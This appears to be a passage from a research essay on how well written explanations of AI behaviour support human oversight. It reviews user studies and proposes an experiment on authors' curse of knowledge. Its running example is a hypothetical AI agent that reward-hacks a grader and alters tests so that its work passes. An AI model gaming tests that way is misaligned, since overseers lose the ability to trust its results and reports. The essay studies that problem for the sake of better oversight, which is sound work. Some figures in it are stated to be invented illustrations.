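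One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the model answered no. The follow-up question was whether they could if they were altered to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. In explaining its first answer, the model had mentioned the different shapes and weights, but also that Oscars are awards and that the game would damage them. A reader could not tell which of these reasons was decisive, and so could not tell whether the alterations would change the answer.

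The readers were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They predicted 63.4% of GPT-4's answers correctly with its explanations and 61.4% without them. The difference is about 15 correct predictions in 700, which could be due to chance or to seeing the questions a second time. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Hong and Roth also had two language models make predictions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average for GPT-3.5, the weaker model, and by about 15 for GPT-4.1, the stronger one. Without explanations, GPT-4.1 was already more accurate than GPT-3.5, so it had less room to improve.

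These gains look far larger than the human one, but people had to choose yes or no, while the models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy from 48% to 81%, mostly because it attempted 91% of the questions instead of 57%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. As with the students, explanations made the model much more willing to commit to an answer but only slightly more accurate.

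The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations help when they contain a rule that also applies to the follow-up. For example, one participant read that US programmes provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict the model's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed a school lunch. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition that the model had not discussed. On one set of follow-ups that changed a condition, people were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one. Both figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing, so people must have been relying on wrong assumptions about how the model would react.

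Hong and Roth mainly wanted to know whether unfaithful explanations, which don't match the model's real decision process, can still help. But the cases with changed conditions also involve omission. Similarly, an imperfect report could help the manager predict how the agent will behave on more coding tasks, but be of little use once customers give it other work.

### Explanations that are wrong about the system

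Explanations can mislead in ways other than omission. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how faithful an explanation was and measured how well people could predict a simulated AI's decisions.

The 200 participants saw wavy curves that the AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a dip. Highlighting on each curve was supposed to mark that stretch. It covered the stretch completely for one group, and Baer and colleagues shifted it for the others so that it overlapped the stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, all participants predicted the AI's decisions for 20 more curves.

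| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Highlighting that was 70% correct was almost useless, since guessing would give 50%. Yet 40% of the people who received it agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct highlighting. The difference between fully correct and 85% correct highlighting was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether slightly unfaithful explanations do any harm.

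Even the fully correct highlighting left out an important fact, that the AI was looking for a peak or a dip. It only showed people where to look. Of the 51 people in that group, 28 got fewer than 16 of the 20 predictions right, and only 14 could describe the rule. One sentence stating the rule would probably have helped them a good deal, but no group received one. The task was artificial, but it illustrates how a completely faithful explanation can still be incomplete for its reader.

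#### Reading a model's reasoning

A manager who wants to know why an agent altered a test might read the reasoning the agent wrote while working. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can identify which steps in such a text led to which others.

Researchers took the reasoning that two models had written while solving simple maths problems. They deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. Then 80 people with university degrees read the texts and tried to pick, from four candidates, the sentence that the later one depended on.

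Readers chose the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody reached 50%, and neither experience with AI nor spending longer on a question helped. On questions where at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only 40% of the time.

Some of the dependencies were strange. In a problem about a runner, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would instead expect it to depend on the sentence that gives the distance.

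This is evidence of unfaithfulness, in that people's interpretation of the text didn't match the process that produced it. The curse of knowledge probably isn't the cause, since the models weren't writing for a reader. The readers' test is also stricter than most overseers need. A reader could follow the arithmetic perfectly and still fail, and the deletions sometimes changed only how the model approached the next step. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat an agent's reasoning as a reliable record of why it altered the test, even if every sentence is clear.

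### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also make people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems.

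Each participant saw eight answers from an AI model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each of five groups, which differed in what accompanied the answer:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
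| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their results only partly support this. Both made people accept more right answers. Acceptance of wrong answers stayed the same with the full reasoning and rose by about four percentage points with the one-sided arguments. That rise is only about four answers, because each group judged about 100 wrong answers.

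The evidence of persuasion is clearer in people's ratings of the full reasoning. When participants found it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. But participants gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had accepted its conclusion. For summaries, accuracy differed by only about one percentage point, and for both kinds of argument, participants judged more accurately when they found the argument helpful. So explanations that readers rate as helpful can make errors harder to detect, but they don't always.

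Arguments for and against the answer were the only addition that clearly reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, by about seven points compared with the answer alone. The reduction was 11 points compared with one-sided arguments, though with groups this small that difference could be due to chance. The one-sided arguments omitted reasons for doubt because the researchers had asked for arguments on one side only, not because anyone had misjudged the reader. The engineers could help the manager in a similar way by including their best argument for a delay.

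### Overseers who don't read

A more basic objection is that better explanations won't change decisions if overseers don't read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Their 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice.

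To catch inattentive participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

Spillner and colleagues later judged that they had hidden the instruction too well. They had also put it in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them, so they may have seen no reason to read closely. Decisions made in under two seconds were also no less accurate (75% right) than those that took over 20 seconds (67%), perhaps because people spent longer on harder cases.

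People took about four times as long to make their final choice with a written explanation as with none, so they didn't ignore the explanations altogether. They seem to have read them mostly when the AI contradicted them. This is sensible for someone making 15 small decisions in a row, but riskier for a manager who already wants to release the agent and may read a reassuring report least carefully.

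*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) argues that people look for information when they expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more. Someone planning their finances with an AI assistant might skip a section on "limitations" because it would make them anxious. This is a position paper without new data, but if it is right, the engineers should put "we only tested coding tasks" next to the 8% as well as in a separate section on limits.

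Readers check more when checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 non-experts decide whether to rely on an AI system's verdict about a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the documents behind the verdict with one click, and they most often named these documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right. They consulted the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, people had to follow links to other websites to check, and they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time.

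This is the best evidence against the fourth premise, because it shows that readers look for missing information if they notice the gap and can fill it quickly. The manager could do the same if the 8% figure linked to test results that a layperson could follow. But the manager has little reason to click the link if the explanation already seems complete.

### Too much detail

Filling every gap, however, could overload the reader. Beretta and Rinzivillo describe someone whose AI agent explains its approach, alternatives and assumptions at every step, until the person can no longer finish the task. Too much explanation can also reduce what people learn, as when computer experts underestimated what their readers knew.

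*Less or More* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with very small devices, explanations slowed people down when they were choosing an AI recommendation. Unstructured explanations slowed them more than twice as much as structured ones that were also always on display. People with explanations also said they understood the reasons for the recommendation better, so the extra time may have been worthwhile.

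Xuan and colleagues also take the risk of overload seriously. Their chatbot mentions a limit only when someone's question shows that it is relevant, because a full list would leave readers to work out which limits mattered. Report writers can't respond to each reader's questions, but they can choose facts based on the decision the reader has to make.

The definition, cause, comparison figures, limit and consequences that the engineers left out would add about 80 words to their sentence. The risk of overloading the manager is therefore a weak reason to omit them, though it is a good reason not to send a long system card instead.

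### When a gap is large enough to matter

None of these studies added the information missing from an explanation and counted how many overseers changed their decision. Most measured beliefs or predictions. Palod and colleagues came closest, because accepting a wrong answer resembles approving a faulty system, but their participants judged exam answers.

For oversight, a useful standard is the rate of wrong approvals, meaning the share of systems that overseers approve although they should have refused or delayed them. For people who monitor a system already in use, it is the rate of missed faults, the share of faults they should have reported but didn't. The effect of an omission is then:

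> Effect = error rate with the original explanation − error rate with the gap filled

The omission matters if this effect exceeds a margin set in advance. Baer and colleagues used a margin of 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions. In practice, the margin should depend on how much harm the errors would do.

By this standard, better comprehension is not enough. If adding a definition of "reward hacking" raises the share of managers who understand the term from 25% to 90%, but they approve the same faulty agents as before, the missing definition did not matter for the decision. The standard also has to count unnecessary delays, because otherwise a report that scared managers out of approving any agent would score best.

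Suppose a company decides on the release of 100 AI agents a year, of which 20 have a fault serious enough to justify a delay. These figures, like the costs that follow, are invented:

| | Original reports | Reports with the gaps filled |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agents approved | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Sound agents delayed | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |

Filling the gaps reduces the rate of wrong approvals by 25 percentage points, which prevents five faulty releases a year. If each would have cost the company $200,000, this saves $1 million. However, the company spends $200,000 on finding and filling the gaps, at $2,000 per report, and loses $120,000 by delaying four more sound agents, at $30,000 each. After these costs of $320,000, it saves $680,000 a year.

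To recover $320,000, the company has to prevent 1.6 faulty releases a year, which is 8% of the 20 faulty agents. The omissions therefore matter to this company if they raise the rate of wrong approvals by more than 8 percentage points.

Better reports might not save money for a company with fewer faulty agents. If only two in 100 were faulty, a reduction of 25 points would prevent one faulty release every two years. That would save an average of $100,000 a year, while the better reports alone would cost $200,000. The company could still save money if it improved only the reports on its riskiest agents, or if a faulty release could cost far more than $200,000.

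## An experiment that isolates the curse of knowledge

Suppose managers who read the engineers' report answer only 40% of the comprehension questions correctly. The engineers may have overestimated what managers know, but they may also have been in a hurry, hidden something or written badly. We can't tell which from the low scores alone. To isolate the curse of knowledge, an experiment has to vary what authors know, record what they expect readers to understand, and test whether adding the missing information helps readers understand.

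None of the studies described so far does all of this for explanations of AI behaviour. The design proposed below combines their methods.

### A lesson from legal writing

Research on contracts shows why the predictions are necessary. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* describes how Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson compared five possible reasons why lawyers write impenetrable documents. One was the curse of knowledge. The others were copying from old contracts, wanting to sound like a lawyer, protecting fees, and the complexity of the law.

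More than 100 lawyers took a test that nonlawyers had taken earlier. Nonlawyers recalled about 38% of what they read in legal language and 45% to 50% of what they read in plain English. Lawyers recalled about 45% of the legal language and just over 50% of the plain English. The researchers had expected lawyers to recall both versions equally well if the curse of knowledge explained legal language, so they rejected that explanation.

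That doesn't follow if the bias is about what lawyers think other people understand. A lawyer who finds legal language tiring can still overestimate how much of it a client will understand. In the tests MIT News describes, nobody asked the lawyers to predict laypeople's scores.

In a later study, *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) isolate a different cause more convincingly. They gave 200 online participants the details of various crimes and had them write laws against some and stories about others. Another 80 wrote either laws or descriptions of laws for tourists. Both groups put more clauses in the middle of their sentences when writing laws. The same people wrote both kinds of text, so a difference in knowledge can't be the reason. The participants were probably imitating how laws usually sound, and people who write AI reports may likewise imitate other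 AI reports.

### Authors who differ only in their training

The experiment starts with a set of case files, each about one AI agent. Each file contains everything a manager needs to decide whether to release the agent, including what the agent did, how often it did so, how often it had done so before, which tasks the tests covered, and how long a fix would take. It also explains every technical term it uses. Half of the agents have a fault serious enough to justify delaying release.

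1. The researchers recruit authors who write reasonably well but have no AI training, and divide them into two groups at random.
2. One group spends a day learning how reinforcement learning works and practising on examples of reward hacking. The other spends a day on an unrelated subject.
3. Every author then receives the same case files and writes a short explanation of each for a manager, with the same time and word limits.

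The files explain the terms to both groups, so a lack of information can't be why an author leaves out a definition. The students who wrote about eye screening, by contrast, may have left out medical advice because they didn't know it. The unrelated course ensures that both groups are equally tired and get equal attention from the researchers.

Warren and colleagues came closest to this when they taught only half of their online workers about social exclusion. But those workers proofread someone else's report, so the experiment did not show whether the lesson would have changed their own writing.

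A day's training is much less than an engineer's years of experience, so the experiment could underestimate the bias of real experts. The training may still be enough to produce the bias, since students in Tullis and Feder's experiments became more optimistic about others after a short study session. The researchers could add a group of working engineers for comparison, though the engineers would differ from the other authors in more than their knowledge of AI.

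The instructions also matter, because authors asked for a "technical report" may write in the style they associate with one. To measure how much convention contributes, the researchers could ask a random half of the authors for a report and the other half for a letter to a manager. Authors would also have to write without language models. Martínez and colleagues asked participants to promise this and excluded those who appeared to have used one anyway.

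### Predictions for every question

After writing an explanation, the author sees the comprehension questions, which other people wrote based on the manager's decision. For each question, the author predicts how many of 100 managers will answer correctly after reading the explanation, and how many would answer correctly without reading anything. The author earns a bonus for accurate predictions.

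Authors who saw the questions before writing could tailor their explanations to them. Even after writing, an author who reads "How often did it do this before?" may remember leaving out that figure and lower the prediction. Authors should therefore predict the overall average before they see any questions. If that first estimate is much higher than the average of their later predictions, they probably noticed gaps when they read the questions.

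Predictions for single questions are more informative than an average, because an author can get the average right while misjudging most of the questions. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) collected such predictions for speech. 120 Mandarin speakers each said 12 ambiguous phrases, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four possible meanings by tone of voice. They thought their listeners had understood 70% of the phrases, but the listeners had understood only 44%. The speakers' confidence only weakly predicted which phrases had been understood (the average correlation was 0.23). They even expected Americans who knew no Chinese to understand half of the recordings, but the Americans picked the right meaning for 35%, when guessing would give 25%.

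#### Knowing and having written

An earlier study suggests that such overestimates have a cause other than the curse of knowledge. For *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly had 40 people say ambiguous sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun". According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, the speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time, while the listeners got 61% right. Another 37 people, who also knew the intended meanings, heard recordings of the speakers and estimated that the listeners had understood 56%.

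These overhearers knew what the speakers meant but did not overestimate how well the listeners understood. Keysar suggests that speaking itself causes the overestimate, partly because it takes effort and partly because speakers are aware of the pauses and stresses they have added. The University of Chicago Chronicle reports that speakers were less prone to overestimate when the ambiguity lay in a single word, a kind of ambiguity that intonation can't resolve. An engineer who has spent an hour rewording a paragraph may similarly overestimate how clear the new wording is.

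The experiment therefore needs predictions from people who did not write the explanations. Trained judges take the same course as the trained authors and read the case files, but write nothing. Uninformed judges have neither the training nor the files. Both groups see the finished explanations and the questions, and predict the same scores that the authors are asked to predict.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
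|---|---|
| Trained judges and uninformed judges, on the same explanations | The effect of knowing more |
| Trained authors and trained judges, on the same explanations | The effect of having written the text |
| Uninformed judges and the readers' actual scores | Ordinary optimism or pessimism |

The main test of the bias compares the two kinds of judges. Trained and untrained authors write different texts, so their predictions could differ and both be accurate. The judges predict scores for the same texts, so any systematic difference between their predictions must come from what they know.

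Even judges without the extra information can be too optimistic, as they were in the experiment with the alternating pictures, so the researchers should measure these judges' error instead of assuming it is zero.

### Four versions for readers

Naive readers, recruited by the criteria described earlier, each see one version of one case. The researchers assign the version at random:

- **No explanation.** Readers learn only that a company wants to release an AI agent. Their scores show what people can work out from the questions alone.
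- **Original explanation.** They read what the author wrote.
- **Restored explanation.** They read the original with the suspected omissions put back and nothing else changed.
- **Padded explanation.** They read the original with irrelevant additions that make it as long as the restored one.

The padded version is necessary because added text can influence readers without informing them. *Whispering sweet nothings*, a review of how salespeople undermine home-loan disclosures, cites an experiment by Eriksson in which people with postgraduate degrees outside mathematics, science and technology rated a research paper's abstract more highly when it included an added formula. Väth and colleagues found a similar effect with irrelevant neuroscience. Those results are about ratings, and padding may well reduce comprehension by burying the useful facts. Whether padding helps or hurts, if a restored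 explanation does better than a padded one of the same length, its content must have helped readers.

A restored version of the engineers' sentence about the grader might add "Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the job." A padded version might add "The agent runs on servers in three countries."

Someone other than the author should restore the missing information, using the list of facts that the decision requires. A second person should repeat the work on some of the explanations, because people can disagree about what is missing. The additions shouldn't repeat the wording of the correct answers, or readers could answer by matching phrases.

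A fifth group consists of outside experts, who know AI but not the case. They read the original explanation and answer the same questions. Their average is the expert score.

Before answering any questions, every reader also decides whether to approve or delay the release. The researchers know which agents have a serious fault, so they can count wrong approvals and unnecessary delays. This would show how many decisions change when someone fills the gaps, which existing research on overseers has not shown.

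### The index applied to reader scores

The bias index measures how far an informed person's estimate drifts towards the informed judgement. With test scores in place of forecasts, it becomes:

> w = (predicted novice score − actual novice score) / (expert score − actual novice score)

The novices are the naive readers of the original explanation. Researchers on hindsight bias use a similar ratio. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* measures how far people's memory of their earlier answer has moved towards the correct one, as a percentage of the distance between the two answers.

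Suppose experts score 90%, novices score 40%, and the author predicted that novices would score 65%. The prediction is 25 points too high and the gap between experts and novices is 50 points, so w is 25/50, or 0.5. If trained judges also predict 65% and uninformed judges predict 50%, the uninformed judges' w is 0.2, and knowledge accounts for the remaining 0.3 of the trained judges' w.

The same formula applies to the speech experiments, with an expert score of 100% because speakers know what they mean. The Mandarin speakers had a w of (70 − 44)/(100 − 44), or about 0.46. Keysar and Henly's speakers had a w of about 0.28. The overhearers' w was about −0.13, which is negative because their estimate was too low. Camerer and colleagues describe values below 0 or above 1 as conceivable but rare.

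If the restored explanation raises the novices' score from 40% to 70%, the omissions account for 30 of the 50 points between novices and experts. The other 20 may reflect knowledge that no short text can supply, or faults such as a confusing order. If the padded version also raises the score, to 45%, only 25 of the 30 points are due to the restored content.

These 30 points show how much readers lost because of the omissions, but they don't show why the author left the information out. The index measures only what the author expected, not how complete the explanation is.

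#### When the index is unstable

When experts and novices score almost the same, w is close to meaningless. Suppose experts score 90%, novices score 85%, and the author predicted 88%. The prediction is only three points too high, but w is 0.6. If a different sample of novices had scored 89%, w would have been −1.

The contracts show how easily this could happen. Lawyers recalled only about seven points more of the legal language than nonlawyers did, so a prediction three points too high would have given a w of 0.43. Camerer and colleagues left three of the 16 markets out of one analysis because they could not measure the bias there.

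Statisticians have studied this problem for ratios in general. According to *Ratios* (2007), when a ratio's denominator is not significantly different from zero, the correct confidence limits are unbounded, so the data can't rule out even enormous values. According to *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007), any method that always produces finite limits can miss its stated confidence level arbitrarily far. That paper offers a simple alternative based on the bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data.

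The researchers should therefore calculate w from the average scores across many questions, because averaging each question's w would give unstable values too much influence. They should also report the overestimate in percentage points, which remains meaningful when w doesn't.

### What the rival causes predict

If the curse of knowledge causes an omission, the author left the fact out because readers seemed to know it already or to be able to work it out. The author should therefore be confident about the corresponding question. Other causes leave different patterns:

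| Cause | Where omissions occur | What authors predict for those questions | Trained and untrained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curse of knowledge | Where authors feel most sure of readers | High scores | Trained authors omit more |
| Carelessness | Anywhere | About the same as for other questions | No difference |
| Self-interest | Among unfavourable facts | Low scores, correctly | No difference if they have the same stake |
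| Poor writing skill | Where things are hard to explain | Often low scores | No difference |
| Convention | Where similar documents leave things out | Possibly low scores | Trained authors omit more if the course taught them the style |

Training could change how people write in both the first and the last case, so comparing the texts is not enough to tell them apart. Someone who imitates technical reports may know that managers won't understand, whereas someone with the curse of knowledge expects them to understand.

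The researchers should compare what authors thought managers would know without reading anything with the scores of readers who received no explanation. Under the curse of knowledge, authors would overestimate this knowledge most for the facts they left out. Comparing predicted and actual scores after reading would be misleading, because readers tend to do badly on questions about missing facts. The difference would be large for those questions even if the author predicted the same score for every question, so omissions would always seem to occur where authors overestimate readers.

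The researchers can also create some of the rival causes. To study self-interest, they could promise a random half of the authors a bonus if the manager approves the release. If those authors leave out more of the agents' faults, and correctly predict that readers won't know about them, they are behaving like the car manufacturer that kept quiet about the brakes. To study carelessness, the researchers could pay some authors according to how well their readers score. This should reduce careless omissions but have less effect on authors who think their explanation is already clear.

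Several causes can operate at once, even in the same sentence. The engineers may have left "grader" undefined because they thought everyone knew the word, and left out the earlier rate because it would have made the increase look worse. The experiment can estimate how common each pattern is, but it can't establish why a particular author left out a particular fact.

### When the author is a language model

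If a model writes the company's reports, the researchers can vary its context, which is the text it receives along with its task, instead of sending half of the writers on a course.

The model receives the same case file in both conditions. In one, it also receives several weeks of engineers' messages about the agent, in which they nickname the grader "Kestrel". In the other, it receives the same volume of messages about an unrelated project. The model then writes an explanation for a manager and predicts the readers' scores. If it writes "the Kestrel problem has returned" without explaining "Kestrel", it has treated a name from its context as common knowledge.

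The model can also predict scores for texts it did not write. If it predicted higher scores for the same texts when it had read the engineers' messages than when it had not, that would show that the context biased its judgement of readers. Asking for the predictions in a new conversation, without saying who wrote the text, would help separate the effect of knowledge from any effect of authorship.

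Zhang's role-play experiments suggest several precautions:

- **Keep the necessary facts in both conditions.** When Zhang removed a hidden event from the input entirely, characters stopped leaking it, but they mentioned the part they could have observed in only 32% of replies. When they received a description of that part, they mentioned it every time. A model without the case file would similarly leave things out because it had never received them.
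- **Use twins for details that a model could guess.** Nobody would guess "Kestrel", but a model might guess that the tests were too short. Two sets of messages that differ only in that detail show whether the model got it from there.
- **Check that the model uses the background when it should.** The model should also write for an engineer on the team, who knows the nickname. If it never uses the messages for any reader, its good results with managers mean little.
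- **Vary the layout.** The features of the prompt that affected leaking most differed between models.

This experiment can't remove what a model learned in training. A model that learned the meaning of "RL" in training has that information in both conditions, and if it leaves the abbreviation undefined in both, the experiment will show no difference. A null result would therefore apply only to knowledge from the context. With an open-weight model, the researchers could train one copy further on documents about a particular subject and another on unrelated documents. This would resemble the authors' course, but only if the subject is new to the model.

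The readers' scores still have to come from people, because a stand-in reader may already know what the explanation leaves out. The researchers should also test several models, since 500 explanations from one model are more like the work of one author than of 500.

### How many readers and authors

The number of readers depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. By the usual standards, a study should have 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. If each reader answers one question, the approximate number of readers needed per group is:

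> n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers in the two groups, and 7.85 follows from the two standards.

| Difference to detect | Readers per group |
|---|---|
| 50% against 60% | About 385 |
| 50% against 70% | About 90 |
| 40% against 70% | About 40 |

With four versions, detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 1,540 readers, and detecting one of 20 points about 360.

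Each reader can answer more than one question, but ten answers from one person give less information than ten from different people, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the others right. If the correlation between a reader's answers is 0.2, ten answers give about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. About 108 readers per group, each answering ten questions, would then be enough to distinguish 50% from 60%.

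The experiment also needs many judges. The influential violin experiment had about 50 people in each group, and Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt calculated that this gave it less than 33% power to detect an effect as small as the one they found in their replications. For their estimate of d = 0.20, a comparison of two groups would need about 390 people in each. The experiment can use fewer judges if each one predicts scores for many explanations, because each judge's average is then more precise.

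#### Why the number of authors matters

Suppose one trained and one untrained author each write an explanation, and 385 people read each. The trained author's readers score 50% and the untrained author's readers score 60%. This is good evidence that the untrained author's explanation is clearer, but two authors with the same training could easily differ that much. To measure the effect of training, the researchers need many authors in each group.

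The experiment then needs more readers too, because people who read the same explanation tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of the variation in scores lies between explanations and each explanation has 20 readers. The experiment then needs 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as many readers. To distinguish 50% from 60%, each group would need about 750 readers and 38 authors, if each author wrote one explanation. With five readers per explanation, each group would need only 462 readers, but 93 authors.

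Comparing original and restored explanations is less demanding because each explanation appears in both versions, so differences between authors largely cancel out. But restoring may help one explanation a lot and another hardly at all, so a result from two or three explanations might not apply to the next one.

The analysis can allow for all of this with a mixed-effects model, which estimates several sources of variation together:

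> log-odds of a correct answer = version + author's training + reader + question + explanation + author

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. The first two terms on the right are the effects of interest. The others allow for differences in readers' ability, the difficulty of questions, and the quality of explanations and their authors. Martínez and colleagues used models of this type to allow for differences between participants and between crimes. Treating every answer as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

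### A version for a small team

A team that is about to publish a report can't train dozens of authors, but it can collect predictions and test them on 20 readers:

1. Someone outside the team writes about eight questions, based on the decision the reader has to make.
2. The author predicts how many of ten naive readers will answer each question correctly. An engineer who knows the project but did not write the report makes the same predictions, and so does an outsider without AI training.
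3. Ten naive readers read the report and answer the questions.
4. The team fills the gaps that the answers reveal and tests the new version on ten other people.

These invented results show how the predictions might help with a diagnosis:

| Question | Author | Other engineer | Outsider | Correct answers | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do more often after its training? | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 | Both engineers overestimate what readers know. |
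| How could altered tests harm a customer? | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | The author gives the wording too much credit. |
| How often did the agent do this before? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The author knew that the figure was missing. |

With one person in each role, these are only clues, but ten readers are enough to reveal large errors. If eight in ten managers could answer a question, four or fewer of ten readers would answer it correctly less than 1% of the time. But a rise from six correct answers to eight after a revision could easily be due to chance.

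If the team has time for only one extra step, the author should write down the predictions before the test. Otherwise, the author can easily see a reader's wrong answer and believe they expected it all along, which is hindsight bias. The author can also use the predictions to see which kinds of facts to check in the next report.

### Results that would count against the hypothesis

The researchers should specify before the experiment which results would count against the curse of knowledge as a cause of bad explanations. Each of these would undermine a different part of the argument:

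- **Trained and uninformed judges predict the same scores for the same texts.** Knowing more would then not have biased anyone's view of readers, at least after a day's training.
- **Trained authors overestimate readers but leave out no more than untrained authors do.** The bias would exist without affecting the explanations.
- **Authors expect low scores on the questions about missing facts.** They would have known that readers lacked the information, so they must have had another reason for leaving it out.
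- **Authors overestimate readers but trained judges do not.** The cause would be authorship, and a colleague from the same team could correct the problem.
- **Restored explanations do no better than padded ones.** The suspected omissions would not be what was holding readers back.
- **Restored explanations improve comprehension but not decisions.** The omissions would be real, but they would not matter for oversight in the cases tested.

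A small experiment can easily miss a real difference, so the researchers should also decide in advance the largest effect they would consider negligible. Suppose they set this at a difference in w of 0.1 between trained and uninformed judges. A 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.08 would then count against the hypothesis, while one from −0.2 to 0.4 would be inconclusive because the experiment was too small.
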